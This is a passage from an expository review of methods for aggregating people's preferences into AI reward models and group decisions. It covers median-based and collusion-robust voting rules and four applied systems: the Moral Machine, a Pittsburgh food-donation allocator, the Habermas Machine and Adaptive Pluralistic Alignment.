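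But these methods ignore how much people care. In the 60/40 town, a majority vote always chooses A and loses 0.8 in average reward compared with always choosing B. Following a randomly chosen resident results in A 60% of the time and loses 0.48. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following random people can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare when a small group with strong preferences disagrees with a large group with weak ones. The loss was limited in their four real datasets because this pattern did not arise.

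Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median instead. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits each person's weights and builds a range of plausible values around them. It then takes the median across people for each feature and chooses the policy with the best worst case over those ranges. If five residents' weights on detail are −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, the median is 0.5. If the last resident claims 300, the median stays at 0.5 but the average rises from 0.3 to 59.7.

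The method assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently, so the decision again splits into separate choices. It would be exactly strategyproof if everyone's weights were known. When the weights for d features are estimated from n answers per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the comparisons cover the full range of possible policies.

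The guarantee on welfare is weaker than it looks. Leaving out constants, the bound on the loss is

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

With 1,000 people and 8 features, each person would have to answer about 800 million questions to bring the second part of the bound below 0.1, though the true loss may be far smaller than the bound. The proof that the first part vanishes as more people participate relies on the median and the average approaching each other, which they don't do if opinions are lopsided. In the 60/40 town, the median preference for A stays at 2 and the average at −0.8 however many residents there are, so the bound needs a further assumption such as symmetry.

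The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) only limits how much a group can gain by lying, but a group's best strategy is still to name its true favourite. This assumes that each group cares only about how often the policy picks that favourite.

### Groups that lie together

Most of these guarantees concern one person lying at a time. In the payment example, suppose three residents say 20 and the other two have a true view of 60. If those two answer honestly, the result is 36 and each has a total cost of 720. If they both say 100, the result is 52 and each one's total cost falls to 640, because each one's exaggeration lowers the other's charge.

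Using the median limits how far a colluding group can move the collective weight. If 10% of residents collude to report an extremely high weight, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest residents' weights to about the 56th. If honest weights follow a normal distribution, this shifts the median by 0.14 standard deviations, no matter how extreme the false reports are. An average has no such limit unless the developers cap each person's reward.

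*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) gives a rule for full rankings that tolerates up to 10% colluding voters, even if they see every honest ballot before they vote. The rule assumes that honest ballots follow the Mallows model, in which each ballot is a random variation on one central ranking. A few outlying ballots can badly distort the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of that ranking, so the rule instead estimates each option's average position. It alternates between improving this estimate and improving its estimate of how honest ballots should vary, which helps it filter out suspicious ones.

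The damage that colluders can do is roughly proportional to their share of the votes and doesn't grow with the number of options. But the theorem requires a large electorate. With 10 options and 5% of voters colluding, it requires at least 40,000 voters, multiplied by further factors that grow slowly.

The assumption about honest voters is a bigger obstacle for the town. The rule treats honest disagreement as noise around a single correct ranking, but the two-stage method exists because residents want different things. If 5% of voters put answers with tables last, they may be an organised group trying to distort the result or residents who use screen readers. The ballots look the same in both cases, so developers need other evidence, such as who the voters are and why they voted that way, before discounting their ballots.

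## Complete systems and how they performed

Four projects have implemented the whole sequence, from individual answers to a group decision. They deal with self-driving cars, donated food, political statements and a chatbot's answers to moral questions. Their developers collected very different amounts of data from each person and tested different parts of the sequence.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should sacrifice. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that can choose among any set of outcomes in such an emergency.

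Each outcome has 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as elderly men, pregnant women and dogs. Each visitor's reward for an outcome is a weighted sum of these features. The choice model, Thurstone-Mosteller, resembles Bradley-Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. With this model, a visitor picks an option whose reward is higher by 1 about 84% of the time, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry.

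Because a car has no time to evaluate over a million reward models in an emergency, the system averages everyone's weights in advance and picks the outcome with the highest reward under the averaged weights. The researchers prove that if a single model of this kind describes the whole population, the Borda count, plurality and most other common voting rules choose that same outcome. The developers don't have to pick a voting rule, but only because averaging the weights has already combined people's preferences.

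Noothigattu and colleagues tested how well they could fit individual weights only on simulated people. They simulated 20 people with preferences over 10 features, and each test involved finding the group's favourite among five options. The Borda winner under the fitted weights matched the winner under the true weights in 84.3% of tests when each person had answered 30 comparisons, and in 92.4% when each had answered 100. Real visitors gave about 14 answers each, or 0.6 per feature, compared with three per feature in the 30-comparison simulation.

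The paper describes estimating each visitor's weights by plain maximum likelihood. When a visitor gives fewer answers than there are weights, this method usually has no finite best estimate, as when Ana always picked the fuller answer. Unless the developers add a penalty, the size of the visitor's weights then depends on when the computer stops searching, and visitors with larger weights count for more in the average.

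To test the averaging step, the researchers generated 3,000 dilemmas and compared the choice under the averaged weights with the Borda winner among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time for dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% for those with ten. Kahng and colleagues later cautioned that this step may lose significant accuracy, although the loss measured in this test was small. However, both choices come from the same fitted models, and the researchers couldn't check either against a collective vote by the 1.3 million visitors because no such vote has been held.

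Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to averaging even when every individual model is correct. They study a population of two groups, each with its own set of weights, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. By their formulas, a 30% minority wins a smaller share of disputes as disagreement becomes more common. It wins 28% when the groups disagree on a third of all dilemmas, 26% when they disagree on half, and only 13% when they disagree on five-sixths.

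Dishonest answers make this worse. Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about sparing those who obey the law. Their weights on the two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the honest average is (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it preferred to spare lawbreakers, the average becomes (0.63, 0) and obeying the law gets no weight. The minority can't improve this result by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its own report, the majority's preference prevails wherever the two groups disagree.

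They argue informally that this can happen without people conspiring, as long as they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. But one visitor among 1.3 million can barely move the average and has little reason to work out a strategy. The shortfall that occurs even when people answer honestly seems a more serious problem for a system of this size.

Chandak and colleagues used data from the same website to train the country models described earlier, which vote under turn-taking rules. Each country's model is trained on far more answers than a single visitor's model, but like any pooled model, it doesn't represent disagreements within the country.

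### Donated food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar recipients. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and on busy days each handled over 100 donations. They tended to choose whichever recipients came to mind, so 20% of the recipients received 70% of the donations.

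In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building a replacement with the people involved. They recruited 3 staff members, representatives of 8 recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and 6 donors. The final system contains 23 individual models, more than the 18 mentioned in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the early sessions, so their models are based on fewer answers.

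Participants built their models in three sessions.

1. They answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers.
2. They wrote a rule of their own by giving points to each factor. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons because they wanted to update their fitted model.
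3. They answered 50 new comparisons as a test, saw both models as unlabelled graphs and chose the one that represented them better.

Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the fitted models at about 90%, but the models averaged 83% in the test with 50 new comparisons. That average covers the 14 participants with results, and individual accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. The participants' own point rules averaged 78%, though they were more accurate than the fitted models for three participants.

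These figures are much higher than the 60% to 70% typical of chatbot data. Participants saw each recipient described by the same few factors that the model used, so the model took into account everything in the question that could sway them. Some of the remaining error may come from the participants. Lee and colleagues noticed that accuracy was low for models of participants who admitted to applying rules inconsistently.

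Of the 15 people who chose between their two models, 10 chose the fitted one. Four of the other five felt that their own rule weighed the factors better. The fifth chose his rule, although it predicted his answers less accurately (76% compared with 90%), because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case choices. The two methods also brought out different views. One staff member's rule favoured poor areas, but in the comparisons she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time, and she kept the fitted model. Her case supports the earlier concern that how developers ask about a preference can affect what they record.

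Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The researchers split each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff members has about five times the influence of each of the eight recipients. For each donation, all the models rank the available organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The system shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

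To compare the system with the dispatchers' earlier decisions, Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index of inequality (0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
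| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so a more equal distribution is weak evidence that the system does what the participants wanted. The shift towards poorer areas is stronger evidence, because all the participants' models gave priority to poverty and random choice didn't produce the shift. But the replay assumes that every organisation would have accepted the food and that a volunteer would have delivered it. In real use, dispatchers choosing from a list of twelve could also go back to their old favourites. When the paper appeared in 2019, using the system for live donations was still the researchers' next step.

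Participants generally thought the combined system was fair, and eight came to see the organisation more favourably. One volunteer's trust fell when she saw that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She also doubted whether everyone had put as much effort into their models as she had.

Lee and colleagues accept that people may try to answer strategically, but they consider it virtually impossible to benefit from doing so because each model votes in many unpredictable decisions. That seems too confident for recipient organisations, whose size and local poverty rate change little between donations. A small food pantry could help itself in most decisions by claiming that small size matters, although a recipient acting alone would gain little because each has about 3% of the votes.

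### Statements that a group can endorse

Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the Habermas Machine to write a statement that all members of a small group might accept on a political question. Like a 2022 forerunner by Bakker and colleagues, it predicts how each person would judge draft statements and combines the predictions. People supply a written opinion instead of a set of comparisons.

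Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe how the machine chooses a statement:

1. A language model reads the members' opinions and writes 16 drafts.
2. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called Schulze picks a winner from the predictions. Like ranked pairs, Schulze chooses any option that beats all the others head to head.
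3. The machine repeats this until it has four winners.
4. The members rank the four statements themselves, and Schulze picks the group's statement.

Members can then criticise the result, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

Over several rounds of data collection, the developers trained the machine to maximise the group's approval. In tests with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, Tessler et al. found that participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but simply sharing opinions with each other did not reduce division.

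Members' real rankings in the last step limit the damage from bad predictions, because the group can reject a statement that the reward model wrongly predicted it would like. But members never see 60 of the 64 drafts, so they can't choose a good statement that the predictions ranked too low. Schulze is also one of the majority rules that Kahng and colleagues proved can fail badly on predicted rankings.

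Chooi and colleagues raise a different objection, that Schulze lets a slim majority override everyone else. In Tessler et al.'s experiments, minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but the rule does not guarantee this for any particular group. Suppose the language model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If 51% of the members slightly prefer the insulting draft to all the others, Schulze selects it.

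They propose instead the proportional veto core from the earlier discussion of voting over policies, but they count statements by how often the language model would write them. To block a statement, the members of a group must all prefer the same set of statements to it, and that set's share of the drafts must be greater than

1 − (the group's share of the members) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.05, a 10% minority needs a set containing more than 95% of the drafts. It prefers all the neutral ones, which make up 99%, so it can block the insult. This protection depends on the language model, though. If half of the drafts were insulting, only a group larger than 55% could block them. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters.

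Sixteen drafts may also be too few. The researchers prove that the statements nobody can block make up at least a share ε of what the language model would write. If that share is only 0.1, there is about a 19% chance that none of the 16 drafts is among them. To find such a statement reliably, their algorithm needs a number of drafts proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε roughly quadruples the number. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

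The experiments use opinions that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze and plurality voting rules sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Statements written by a language model specifically to find common ground did well, but much worse when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population. Nobody has shown with real groups that members would be happier under the new rule.

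The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that such tools should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. A group may agree on a statement without its members understanding each other any better.

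### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman's pipeline, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, is designed for people whose values change over time. Each person's reward function combines a few shared basic functions, as in the low-rank methods described earlier. When someone asks a question, a language model writes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can replace the voting rule without refitting anything. They also periodically recruit new people, fit personal weights for them from a small number of answers, and add their reward models to the jury pool. The basic functions stay fixed, so each update only requires fitting the new people's weights.

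Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries to test how the pipeline handles changing values. Their rewards depended on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. A language model wrote ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witch trials, and other copies of the model scored the answers on the six concerns. For each combination of question and century, 200 random juries of 30 then voted under four rules.

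The four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries. On women's rights, plurality and instant runoff usually picked an answer that rejected equal rights as contrary to a divine order, while the Borda count and Copeland's method usually picked one that gave the vote to women who had worked in wartime factories and hospitals. Each of these winners came first in only 55% to 67% of the random juries, so the result also depended heavily on which jurors were selected.

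The differences between centuries are weak evidence about real people because, as Freedman acknowledges, they largely follow from the hand-chosen weights. The six moral concerns also leave out a lot. Under every rule, for example, the 20th-century juries most often chose an answer calling on the state to punish witches. Many people would reject that answer simply because they don't believe in witches, but the simulated jurors can't have beliefs about facts.

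Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can drift from the current population if developers keep only the people recruited in the last ω rounds. The distance is at most the sum of three terms: the average error in the jurors' estimated weights, an error from having a limited number of jurors, and a term for outdated views,

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

where δ is the most that the population's values can change between rounds. If δ is 0.02, keeping five rounds adds at most 0.04 and keeping eleven adds at most 0.10. Shortening the window leaves fewer jurors, and with six basic functions, halving the bound on that error takes more than 32 times as many. The theorem measures only changes that the fixed basic functions can express. If residents began to care about something entirely new, the jury could miss it however often the developers recruited.

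Freedman uses instant runoff as the main rule because exact copies of an answer don't affect the result. Language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, which could otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors. Chooi and colleagues consider this property a weakness because it discards information about how often the model writes each kind of answer and gives no guarantee for answers that are merely similar. Ignoring copies seems safer when the language model is biased, since repeating a view then gives it no advantage. If everyone accepts the model as neutral, how often it drafts a statement is a reasonable measure of how extreme that statement is.

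### The four systems compared

| System | Answers per person | Accuracy per person | Group decision checked against real votes? | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | About 14 comparisons | Not measured on real people | No, only against the fitted models | Anyone who didn't visit the website |
| Food donations | About 100 comparisons | 83% on average, from 56% to 94% | No, but compared with dispatchers' past decisions | The people who eat the food |
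| Habermas Machine | A written opinion, criticisms and rankings of statements | Matters only for the shortlist | Yes, for the choice among the last four statements | People outside the United Kingdom |
| Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment | 20 simulated comparisons | 86% to 91% of new pairs, all simulated | No | Everyone, since no real people took part |

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment exists only in simulation. The Moral Machine system learned from real answers, but it has made choices only in hypothetical dilemmas. The food system's replay used data from real donations but didn't send any food. Its participants also tried the system individually, each picking a recipient from its recommendations. The Habermas Machine is the only one of these systems that predicted people's preferences and then had those same people vote on its results as a group.

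The missing check would be easy to run for the food system. The researchers could ask the participants to rank ten possible recipients for each of 30 past donations, apply the same weighted Borda count to those rankings, and see how often the system picks the same winner. The Habermas Machine collects similar data every time it runs, because members rank four statements and the system can also predict those rankings.

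Such a check wouldn't show what the people left out would have wanted. Lee and colleagues couldn't contact the food pantries' clients because 412 Food Rescue didn't have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Staff of recipient organisations spoke for the clients instead, with 24% of the votes. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The researchers planned to recruit clients and members of minorities directly for the next version.
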